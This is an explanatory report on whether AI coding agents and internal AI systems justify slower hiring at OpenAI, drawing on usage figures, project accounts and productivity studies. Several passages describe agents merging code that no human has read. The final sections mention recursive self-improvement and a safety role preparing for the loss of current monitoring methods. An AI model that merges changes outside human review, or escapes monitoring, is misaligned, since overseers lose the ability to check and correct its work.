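Altman argued that OpenAI should hire more slowly because AI lets engineers get much more done. OpenAI's own engineers are the obvious test of this claim, because by December 2025 they did most of their AI-assisted work with Codex. The company has published figures on their use of Codex and described several products that small teams built with it. These accounts show that a few engineers can now produce a great deal of working software, but they are weaker evidence of how many engineers OpenAI needs.

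### How an engineer works with Codex

How an engineer describes a task to Codex strongly affects the result. The team that built the Android version of Sora, OpenAI's video app, got unreliable results when it asked Codex to build a settings screen with almost no context. It got far better results when it asked Codex to follow the structure of an existing screen (Hum and Marsan, 2025, *How we used Codex to build Sora for Android in 28 days*). For larger changes, the engineers first had Codex read the relevant files and explain how the feature worked, and they corrected its mistakes. They had it write a plan listing the files it would change before they let it start coding. They also kept files of standing instructions alongside the code so that each new session followed the team's rules.

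Codex edits the code, runs it, reads the errors and tries again. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes an OpenAI project in which this loop became almost fully automatic. Given a single prompt, Codex could reproduce a reported bug, record a video of it, write a fix, and operate the app to check that the fix worked. It could then record a second video and open a pull request.

On most software teams, another engineer then reviews the pull request. OpenAI uses Codex for this step too, and trained a version of its model to review code by tracing how a change affects the rest of the program and running the tests. On Lopopolo's team, the agent that wrote the code responds to comments from the reviewing agents and revises its work until they have no more objections. People can review the result but don't have to, and the agent often merges the change itself.

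An agent can spend hours on one task, so engineers start more agents while they wait. Sottiaux said in The Pixel Pioneers' *How Codex is built* (2026) that a typical engineer on the Codex team ran four to eight agents at once.

### What OpenAI's figures on internal use measure

OpenAI's newest published figures on its own use of Codex appear to be from June 2026.

| Date | Figure | What it measures |
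|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | just over half | engineers who used Codex |
| October 2025 | nearly all | engineers who used Codex |
| October 2025 | 92% | technical staff who used Codex daily |
| October 2025 | 70% more | pull requests merged per week |
| December 2025 | from 20% to 80% | share of code that agents wrote |
| March 2026 | over 90% | Codex's share of the average engineer's AI output, compared with ChatGPT |
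| June 2026 | 99% | the same |
| June 2026 | 27 times the November 2025 level | AI output of the median user in engineering |

Most of the 2025 figures come from OpenAI's *Codex is now generally available* (2025), and the 92% comes from VentureBeat. The 2026 figures come from *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) and OpenAI's summary of that paper, *How agents are transforming work* (2026). Johnston and most of his co-authors work for OpenAI, and the company paid two outside academics as contractors.

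Only the 70% increase measures finished changes, and OpenAI's announcement didn't explain what it compared. If OpenAI compared Codex users with colleagues who didn't use it, the non-users were a tiny group by October and may have done different work. If it compared the same engineers before and after they started using Codex, other changes during those months could explain part of the increase.

At OpenAI's developer event that month, Altman said "almost all new code written at OpenAI today is written by Codex users", according to TechYes' *Sam Altman*. Nearly every engineer used Codex, so the statement would have been true even if they had typed most of the code themselves.

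OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in a talk that agents had gone from writing 20% of code to writing 80% over the month of December, according to Shopifreaks' *OpenAI President Greg Brockman says agentic coding tools went from writing 20%* (2026). It isn't clear from the report whether he meant OpenAI's code or programming in general.

Early in 2026 Brockman told staff to turn to agents first for technical work. Johnston and colleagues also mention training sessions and a wider internal effort to spread Codex between December and April. The high usage in June is therefore partly a result of company policy, which makes it weaker evidence that staff found the tool useful. But engineers had already moved most of their AI use to Codex before Brockman's instruction.

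The 2026 figures count output tokens, the short pieces of text that a model generates. The 99% figure means that the average engineer got almost all their AI output from Codex instead of ChatGPT, not that AI wrote 99% of OpenAI's code. An agent also generates tokens while it plans, runs commands and tries ideas that fail, so 27 times as many tokens does not mean 27 times as much work.

Johnston and colleagues also found that 28.6% of Codex users at OpenAI ran at least five agents at once at some point in the week before 11 June. Only 10.7% never ran more than one at a time, compared with about two-thirds of users at other organisations. On 11 June, the median OpenAI employee's agents ran for a total of 2.5 hours. For the most intensive 1% of users, the total was about 71 hours a day, roughly equal to three agents working around the clock.

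As The Next Web pointed out, every statistic in the paper comes from OpenAI, which sells Codex. Epoch AI made an outside check using Codex's public code. It used three AI models to estimate how long an experienced engineer without AI would have needed for each change merged by 41 core contributors. By these estimates, contributors produced at least 24 hours' worth of work on 1% of their working days in the last quarter of 2025, 5.1% in the first quarter of 2026 and 8.2% in the second. This fits Brockman's account of a jump around December.

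Epoch AI treats its estimates as an upper limit on the time saved, because engineers without AI would have built less or built it differently. The estimates also varied by model, and for the median pull request the highest was 2.5 times the lowest. On three-quarters of working days in the second quarter, a contributor's merged changes came to less than 12 hours of unaided work. Some of these people probably also did work outside the public code, but on most days a very hard-working engineer could have produced the visible output without AI.

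### Small teams and what they built

| Project | Team | Time | Codex's share of the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud version of Codex, 2025 | 8 engineers and 9 others | 7 weeks | no figure |
| Sora for Android, 2025 | 4 engineers | 4 weeks | about 85% |
| Internal product, 2025–26 | 3 engineers, later 7 | 5 months | all |
| Codex app, 2026 | no figure | no figure | over 90% |

OpenAI first released Codex in April 2025 as a command-line tool, according to Johnston and colleagues. In May, seven weeks after the team wrote its first lines of code, OpenAI launched a cloud version that runs in its own environment. French-Owen's essay, *Reflections on OpenAI*, lists about eight engineers, four researchers, two designers, two people in sales and marketing, and a product manager on the team. They built the environment where the agent runs code, adapted a model for editing code, and connected the product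 to version control. French-Owen says earlier work by several other teams made this possible.

French-Owen doesn't estimate how much of the code AI wrote, but OpenAI built this major product with a small team before agents could take on long tasks. He thought the project would have failed without such a senior group, and the team also worked very long hours. Experienced engineers probably explain some of the later projects' speed too.

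Four engineers built Sora for Android between 8 October and 5 November 2025. Employees had a version to use after 18 days, and the app launched publicly ten days later. It ranked first in Google's app store on launch day. Hum and Marsan report a crash-free rate of 99.9% and estimate that Codex wrote 85% of the code.

The engineers designed the app's structure themselves, wrote the login and basic networking code, and completed a few features for Codex to imitate. They also had the finished iPhone app, which Codex could read and translate into the Android app's programming language. When they simply told Codex to build the whole Android app from the iPhone code, the app technically worked, but its code was unreliable and it was not good enough to use.

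Four engineers working for four weeks is 16 engineer-weeks, not counting the earlier work on the iPhone app and the servers behind it. Hum and Marsan are giving an impression when they say that an app like this would usually take many engineers several months. OpenAI withdrew Sora in April 2026, less than six months after the Android launch, so there is little evidence of how easy the code would have been to maintain.

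Lopopolo's team went further and banned hand-written code. It started an internal product from scratch in late August 2025. Five months later, the product had about a million lines of code, hundreds of users inside OpenAI and some outside testers. The engineers had merged about 1,500 pull requests, which Lopopolo puts at 3.5 per engineer per day. That rate is consistent with an average of about four engineers on a team that grew from three to seven.

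At this pace, people also couldn't have read all the code. A million lines over 1,500 pull requests averages about 670 lines per request, and each engineer would have had to read some 2,300 new lines a day.

Lopopolo estimates that the project took a tenth of the time it would have taken by hand, but no team would have written the same million lines that way. For example, his team sometimes had Codex write a replacement for part of a public library because that was easier than working around the library's quirks. Engineers without AI would more often have accepted the quirks.

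The project also needed a lot of human work other than coding. Progress was slow at first because Codex lacked the necessary tools and structure, which the engineers had to supply. For a time, they spent every Friday cleaning up poor AI-written code. They later wrote down rules for good code and had agents do most of the cleaning. Lopopolo acknowledges that nobody yet knows how well such a code base holds together over years, and he warns against expecting the same results on projects without a similar investment.

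Codex also wrote most of the Codex app, which was released in early 2026. The team estimated that Codex wrote more than 90% of it, according to The Pixel Pioneers.

OODA Loop's *An open-source spec for Codex orchestration* describes how the engineers on the product without hand-written code had reached the limit of their attention. Each could manage three to five Codex sessions before switching between them hurt productivity, Claw Times reports. In response, OpenAI built Symphony, which assigns an agent to every open item on a team's task list and has people check the results. Some teams merged 500% more pull requests, or six times as many, in their first three weeks with it, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI releases Symphony to automate Codex work through Linear*. Those may have been the teams with the largest gains, and three weeks is too short to learn whether the extra changes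 were worth making.

### Whether the projects support slower hiring

OpenAI sells Codex and chose which projects to write about. If other teams tried the same methods and failed, the company had little reason to say so. None of the projects had a comparison team working without AI. Altman already favoured small teams before Codex could do most of the coding, so the size of these teams may partly reflect his preference.

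Even so, four engineers launched a popular app in four weeks, which shows what strong engineers can do with new code. But OpenAI's need for engineers depends on their average productivity across all its software, including old code that many teams share, such as the main server program that French-Owen called a dumping ground.

### Two studies of other developers

Research on other companies gives a better idea of the average. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a medium-sized software company. In June 2025 the company's technology chief set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. Developers could use AI tools without spending limits.

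The company reached that point in ten months. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. The typical pull request also became larger, so developers hadn't just split their work into smaller pieces. The share of merged changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality but weaker evidence against slower damage, such as code becoming harder to change.

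To find out how much of the rise AI caused, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI, relative to coworkers whose AI use didn't change in the same months. They found a gain of 1.46 times. The rest of the rise occurred among AI users and non-users alike. AI may have caused some of that too, for example through automated code review, so the true effect could be anywhere from about 1.5 to 2.09 times.

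Adopting AI raised output by 44% in code bases created since 2022 and by 12% in older ones, though the 12% gain could be due to chance. The heaviest users roughly tripled their output, while light users gained nothing. OpenAI's engineers resemble the heavy users, so their gains are probably towards the upper end. But He and colleagues caution that productive developers may simply use AI more.

OpenAI also doesn't seem to have needed fewer developers. Its total number of pull requests rose by a factor of 3.1, while the number per active developer rose by a factor of 2.09, so the number of active developers must have grown by nearly half. Some of that growth probably came from managers who had started writing code again, since managers gained more from AI than any other group.

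In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied what happens between writing code and releasing software, using data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people used such tools.

Adopting every kind of AI tool raised the number of commits, or saved sets of code changes, by 180%. The number of projects a developer worked on rose by 50%, and the number of releases by 30%.

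Comparing 180% with 30% is slightly unfair, because the 30% covers only tools that complete code as the developer types and agents that work alongside the developer. Eastwood explains in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* that Demirer and colleagues didn't estimate how agents that work alone affect releases, because those agents can't release software. The tools covered by the 30% raised commits by 140%, so most of the gain in commits still didn't carry through to releases.

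Demirer and colleagues also found that more new apps appeared on four large marketplaces from mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise. Either the extra apps were poor or people had trouble finding them.

These results apply only loosely to OpenAI. The study relies mainly on public code and doesn't cover software that companies build for their own use. The number of releases is also a poor measure for a company that updates its products constantly. The Codex team gives colleagues a new version up to three or four times a day, a pace that depends partly on the team's habits.

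### How bottlenecks limit the saving in staff

Faster coding leaves each person with more work deciding what to build, checking that it works and taking responsibility for it. Hum and Marsan always had something waiting for review, and they compared running several Codex sessions to leading a group of new engineers. Lopopolo's team was limited by how much people could test. Sottiaux said at an event covered by ShiftMag's *OpenAI Shares How They’re Turning Engineers into AI Team Leads* that the slowest step had first been generating code and then reviewing it. Each time his team solved one bottleneck, another appeared.

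Demirer and colleagues estimate the strength of such bottlenecks using the elasticity of substitution between AI's output at one stage and human effort at the next, which they put at 0.25. It measures how easily more of one input can make up for a shortage of the other. At zero, the two are useful only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes.

A simplified version of their model shows what 0.25 implies. Let X be the amount of code, H the human effort at the next stage, and Y the finished output, with equal weight on each input for illustration:

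Y = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

The exponent is −3 because the elasticity is 0.25, and (0.25 − 1) / 0.25 = −3. If the amount of code doubles and human effort stays the same, output rises by only 21%. Unlimited code would raise it by 26%. The exact ceiling depends on the weights, but output can exceed it only if more people do the later work or get help doing it faster.

The company that He and colleagues studied eased its review bottleneck by having people review a smaller share of the code. Pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had twice as many to handle. The share of pull requests with human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from 39% to 21%. The share with automated review rose from about 19% to 84%.

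OpenAI has moved in the same direction. Brockman said the company still makes sure that a human is responsible for all merged code, but on Lopopolo's team that person may never have read it. Skipping that reading saves engineers time now, but they may need more time later if agents miss serious faults. The size of that risk depends on how good automated review becomes. If it keeps improving, the studies will understate what a small team can do, because their data end in spring 2026.

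A gain in output per engineer can be turned into a rough saving in staff, if the amount of work stays the same.

| Output per engineer | Basis | Engineers needed for the same work |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | releases, Demirer and colleagues | 77% |
| 1.46 times | lower estimate, He and colleagues | 68% |
| 2.09 times | upper estimate, He and colleagues | 48% |
| 10 times | one project, Lopopolo | 10% |

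OpenAI doesn't publish how many engineers it has. Software engineering made up 39% of its job openings in July 2026. If the same share of its estimated 4,200 employees at the time of the January pledge were software engineers, it had about 1,640. The estimates of He and colleagues imply that OpenAI could have done the same engineering work with 520 to 850 fewer people, equal to three to five months of net hiring at the pace before the pledge. Applying the tenfold gain to every engineer would save only about nine months of hiring.

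AI could therefore justify pausing OpenAI's headcount growth for several months, or slowing it for longer. It would justify a lasting slowdown only if the gains kept growing or spread to other kinds of work, and if OpenAI didn't find more for its engineers to do.

### Cheaper software and the demand for engineers

A company that can build a feature with a third less effort will usually want more features. With engineers 1.46 times as productive, OpenAI would need as many of them as before if it took on 46% more work.

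OpenAI said its engineers became more willing to try ideas and discard those that failed when they worked with Symphony, according to IT Brief UK. Product managers and designers could also request a feature by adding it to the task list, and receive a video of the result. This creates extra work because engineers must check requests that nobody would once have made, and someone must maintain any feature OpenAI keeps.

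Demirer told Eastwood that companies can respond to AI by making their teams smaller. They can then move people to late-stage work such as merging, releasing and maintaining software, or keep all their developers and form more teams for more projects. The last option matches Altman's 2025 statement that he wanted OpenAI to do a lot more things with small teams. A company can keep its teams small and still hire quickly, because it can add more teams.

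The teams that relied most on Codex grew. Lopopolo's team went from three engineers to seven within five months, although its tools let it work without hand-written code from the start. The group behind the Codex products had about 40 people in 2026, according to Engineering Leadership, compared with 17 for the May 2025 launch. The two counts may not cover exactly the same roles, but the second is more than double the first, while OpenAI as a whole grew by roughly 50% between mid-2025 and March 2026. By then the group was also responsible for a desktop app, extensions for code editors and an open-source version of the agent.

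## AI in OpenAI's support, sales, finance and research work

If 39% of OpenAI's staff are software engineers, about six in ten do other jobs, so slowing hiring across the company would require saving labor in those jobs too. In September 2025 OpenAI began publishing *OpenAI on OpenAI*, a series of posts about AI systems it had built for its own sales, support and finance teams. The posts are also advertising, and those on support, sales and contracts end by inviting readers to use ChatGPT in their own business.

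AI can affect staffing in at least three ways. A company may stop filling a job because AI now does the work. A team may take on more work without growing, so the company doesn't add jobs it would otherwise have needed. AI may also create new work that requires more people. The table shows which effect best fits each case.

| Work | Published staff numbers | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Customer support | none | unclear |
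| Preparing for sales calls | sales team tripled in under a year | new work that needs more people |
| Answering sales enquiries | none | probably more work without more staff |
| Contract review | "same-sized team" | more work without more staff |
| Finance as a whole | about 200, up from a "small" team in 2024 | new work that needs more people |
| Data analysis | none | probably more work without more staff |
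| Research | none | new work that needs more people, judging by job adverts |

None of these accounts identifies a job that OpenAI stopped filling.

### Customer support

OpenAI receives millions of support requests a year. OpenAI (2025) describes a system that answers them by chat, email and phone, using guidance that the company updates based on real conversations. The system first answered simple questions and later also handled refunds, invoices and queries about outages. Other programs check its replies for tone, accuracy and compliance with OpenAI's policies.

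Support staff still answer customers, but they also improve the system by picking out good and bad conversations to use as tests. Some build small automations. A separate tool searches support tickets for common complaints, a job that used to take weeks, according to OpenAI (2025).

OpenAI claims faster answers but gives no figure for the time saved or for the share of requests the system resolves alone. It also hasn't published the size of the support team. Because requests were multiplying every year, the team could have grown quickly even if AI handled most of the increase. OpenAI was advertising for more support engineers in autumn 2026 than in August, so it still needed people for some technical support.

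### Sales

OpenAI's salespeople often spent an hour preparing for a half-hour call. The company's AI sales assistant now sends them a daily briefing in Slack with each customer's history, notes from earlier calls and recent product changes. It also summarises meetings and answers product questions with links to the original documents. Experienced salespeople helped define a good briefing, and product experts check a sample of answers every week.

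OpenAI (2025) claims that the assistant makes the average salesperson 20% more productive, but doesn't explain how it measured this. The sales team tripled in less than a year. If it grew from 100 people to 300, for example, a 20% gain would let those 300 do the work of 360, so the assistant would have saved 60 hires while OpenAI made 200. Demand for OpenAI's products affected the team's size much more than the assistant did.

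A second system answers companies that ask about buying ChatGPT. Tens of thousands got in touch every month, and salespeople could speak to only a small fraction of them. The system looks up product documents and policies, then replies in the customer's language within minutes. It passes the conversation to a salesperson if the customer looks large enough for an enterprise contract.

Salespeople corrected every draft during training. OpenAI (2025) reports that accuracy on first emails rose from 60% to more than 98% within weeks, but doesn't define accuracy.

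OpenAI says that "hiring linearly wasn't sustainable", so the system probably spared it some hiring. But many of these companies had previously received only an automated message telling them to sign up online, so the system mostly replaced that message rather than a salesperson's reply. OpenAI also says these enquiries became one of its strongest sources of growth, which means the system created work for the sales team too.

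### Finance

Contract review is the clearest case of a team doing more work without growing. Someone in finance used to read each signed contract and type its dates, billing terms and renewal clauses into a spreadsheet. The contract agent now reads the documents, including scans and phone photos, puts the relevant passages into a table, and marks unusual terms with an explanation. A finance employee then reviews the results and confirms how OpenAI should account for the revenue.

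OpenAI built the agent to handle a growing workload. Wei An Lee, an engineer on the project, said the team had gone from hundreds of contracts a month to more than a thousand in under six months while hiring only one person. OpenAI (2025) claims that the agent cut reviews in half.

In May, OpenAI (2026) made the larger claim that its finance team had used Codex to process "5x more contracts with the same-sized team". Halving the time per contract would only double the team's capacity. A fivefold increase requires cutting that time by 80%, so either the tools had improved a lot since September or some of the increase had another cause. OpenAI gives no starting date for the comparison.

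The number of jobs involved is probably small. If ten people reviewed contracts, OpenAI would have needed 40 more to do five times the work at the old speed. Before the January pledge, its headcount was growing by about that many people a week.

"Same-sized" presumably refers to the contract reviewers, because the finance department as a whole grew. Sarah Friar, the chief financial officer, recalls that the finance team was small when she joined in 2024. The department now has about 200 people, according to IT Brief New Zealand. Friar considers that lean for a company of OpenAI's size, but says some areas, such as economic research and pricing, are larger than usual because AI leaves room for more analysis. Other companies often put such teams in different departments, so AI may not be the reason OpenAI has them.

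Tax work comes closest to being a job that OpenAI no longer fills. Friar said in a webcast that employees used to look up and fill in each tax form, but software now does this for every form and the tax staff check the results. She didn't say that OpenAI had cut any jobs.

Finance staff also use AI to answer investors' questions. Friar (2026), in *What building an AI-native finance function taught me*, says a first draft that once took hours now takes seconds. The investor relations team then edits it and checks that different investors get consistent answers. For the monthly accounts, AI can suggest why spending differed from the budget, but an employee approves the numbers. Friar's two main goals, accounts that are always up to date and a forecast that updates itself, had not yet been met in August 2026.

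Some of the savings may fall outside finance. One employee who had never written code used Codex to build a tool that turns monthly advertising forecasts into weekly and daily plans. Without Codex, an engineer might have had to build it, or nobody might have built it.

### The data agent

*Inside OpenAI's in-house data agent* (Xu, Suresh and Tang, 2026), published three days after the January pledge, describes a system that lets employees analyse company data by asking questions in ordinary English. OpenAI has about 70,000 datasets, many of them similar, and finding the right one can take longer than the analysis.

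The agent first searches descriptions of the data, past queries, company documents and corrections that users have saved. To help with this, Codex reads the code that produces important tables and records what each contains. The agent then writes a database query and runs it, using only data the employee has permission to see. If the result looks wrong, for example because it is empty, the agent looks for the mistake and tries again. It returns its answer with its assumptions and links to the underlying results.

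Saved corrections can make the agent much faster. In one example, it spent more than 22 minutes on a question about image generation without them and 82 seconds with them.

Employees still have to choose the question and judge the answer. Emma Tang, who runs data infrastructure at OpenAI, told VentureBeat that the agent is often overconfident and starts its analysis with the wrong table. Her team now instructs it to check more sources first. The employees who benefit most may have trouble spotting the remaining mistakes, since many of them couldn't have written the query themselves.

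Two engineers built the agent in three months, and AI wrote 70% of its code. The team estimates that it saves two to four hours per query, and VentureBeat reports that thousands of employees use it daily. OpenAI can't have avoided hiring as many analysts as those savings imply, because most of the questions would probably have gone unanswered without the agent. If 2,000 people each asked one question a day, the agent would save 4,000 to 8,000 hours daily, equal to the work of 500 to 1,000 full-time analysts. Tang considers the analysis it makes possible a bigger benefit than the time saved.

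OpenAI hasn't published how many data analysts it had before or after it introduced the agent. It was still advertising for data scientists in autumn 2026, though for fewer than in August. VentureBeat asked Tang whether the faster pace worried her colleagues after layoffs at other companies. She replied that what OpenAI could do "still doesn't match our ambitions, not even one bit".

Tang also said that OpenAI had 5,000 employees. The interview is undated but mentions events from February 2026, so it probably took place around the time the Financial Times reported 4,500. Her number is rounded, but it comes from a named manager rather than anonymous sources. If OpenAI started from 5,000 employees, its plan to reach 8,000 would mean slightly slower percentage growth than before.

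### The goal of automating research

In October 2025, Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, set a goal of automating the company's research, with an AI system that has the abilities of a research intern by September 2026 and a fully autonomous researcher by March 2028, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI targets full-scale autonomous AI researcher by early 2028*.

On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had reached its goal of building an AI research intern. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Constantin's *We now have an AI research intern* (2026) reports that Altman repeated the claim at OpenAI's developer event later that month.

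In October the goal was a system that would significantly accelerate human research, but the September definition covers which tasks the system can do, not how much faster research becomes. OpenAI says many employees believe agents are meaningfully speeding up their research, but it expects overall progress to be slower than its figures for code and experiments suggest. It still aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028, but now describes one working under human supervision.

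In *An Alien Mind*, an essay published the same day, Pachocki (2026) wrote that if development continued on its current path, AI systems would "increasingly drive their own development" in the next few years. He was describing recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build more capable AI, which can then do more of the next round of work. He expected this to become central to scientific research.

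Pachocki did not think the field should greatly accelerate AI research, especially in the short term. He argued that no company could responsibly keep expanding its systems at full speed for much longer, because methods for aligning and monitoring them weren't good enough. He hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common and wanted people to stay involved in research, but he didn't discuss how many researchers OpenAI would need.

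### How much of the research AI does

In mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays (eight hours of an agent running) for every workday of human labour. Before June, agents had run for less time in total than people worked. This ratio is the closest figure to the share of OpenAI's research that AI does, which the company hasn't published.

Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, describes this as more than three days of research output for each day that humans work. But the figure measures activity rather than output, as do OpenAI's token counts for Codex. OpenAI also counts everyone in the research organisation as a researcher, including managers and people who maintain its computing systems.

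According to OpenAI, each person who runs experiments was running more of them in August than at any time since the company began counting in January 2025, though it also had much more computing power by then. Agents were writing more research code, monitoring more training runs and giving more technical help, but they did very little high-level planning, and people still chose which ideas to pursue. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. Those tasks are much shorter than the "few days" in OpenAI's definition of an intern.

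The clearest sign of agents replacing human effort is in technical help. Several teams had held regular sessions to help researchers fix their experiments. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team ended its sessions and used the time saved to improve its systems. Questions also declined in one of the main channels where researchers ask other teams for support. OpenAI did not report cutting any jobs.

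### Whether research hiring changed

OpenAI's plan for 8,000 employees included more research staff, but the company has not published how many researchers it had before or after the pledge, so outsiders cannot tell whether research hiring slowed.

Automating research has created jobs at OpenAI. The company advertises in *Research Engineer / Research Scientist / AI Systems Engineer, RSI* for people to build research agents, test their judgement and connect them to its systems. The salary is $295,000 to $445,000 a year, plus shares. The median OpenAI researcher uses more than $600 of computing a day to run agents, at the prices the company charges customers, and the top tenth each use at least $7,000. Over 250 working days, $7,000 a day comes to $1.75 million, or about four to six times the advertised salary, although OpenAI's own costs are presumably lower than its prices.

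OpenAI has a reason to hire more researchers when each one gets more done, but only if it has enough computing power for their experiments. OpenAI expects computing power may become a more important limit as agents remove other bottlenecks. If it does, a new researcher would take some of their computing time from colleagues, and hiring could slow even though each person was more productive.

The Irish Times' *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026) links the departures of some senior researchers in early 2026 to the company's focus on ChatGPT and quotes a complaint that original research had become difficult there. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, rejected this and said that long-term research still received most of OpenAI's computing power and investment.

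OpenAI is also hiring people to manage the risks of automated research. It has advertised a role titled *Researcher, Recursive Self-Improvement Safety*, paying $380,000 to $500,000. The work includes finding dangerous behaviour in models, preparing for the loss of current monitoring methods, and tracking how close OpenAI is to automating its technical staff's work.
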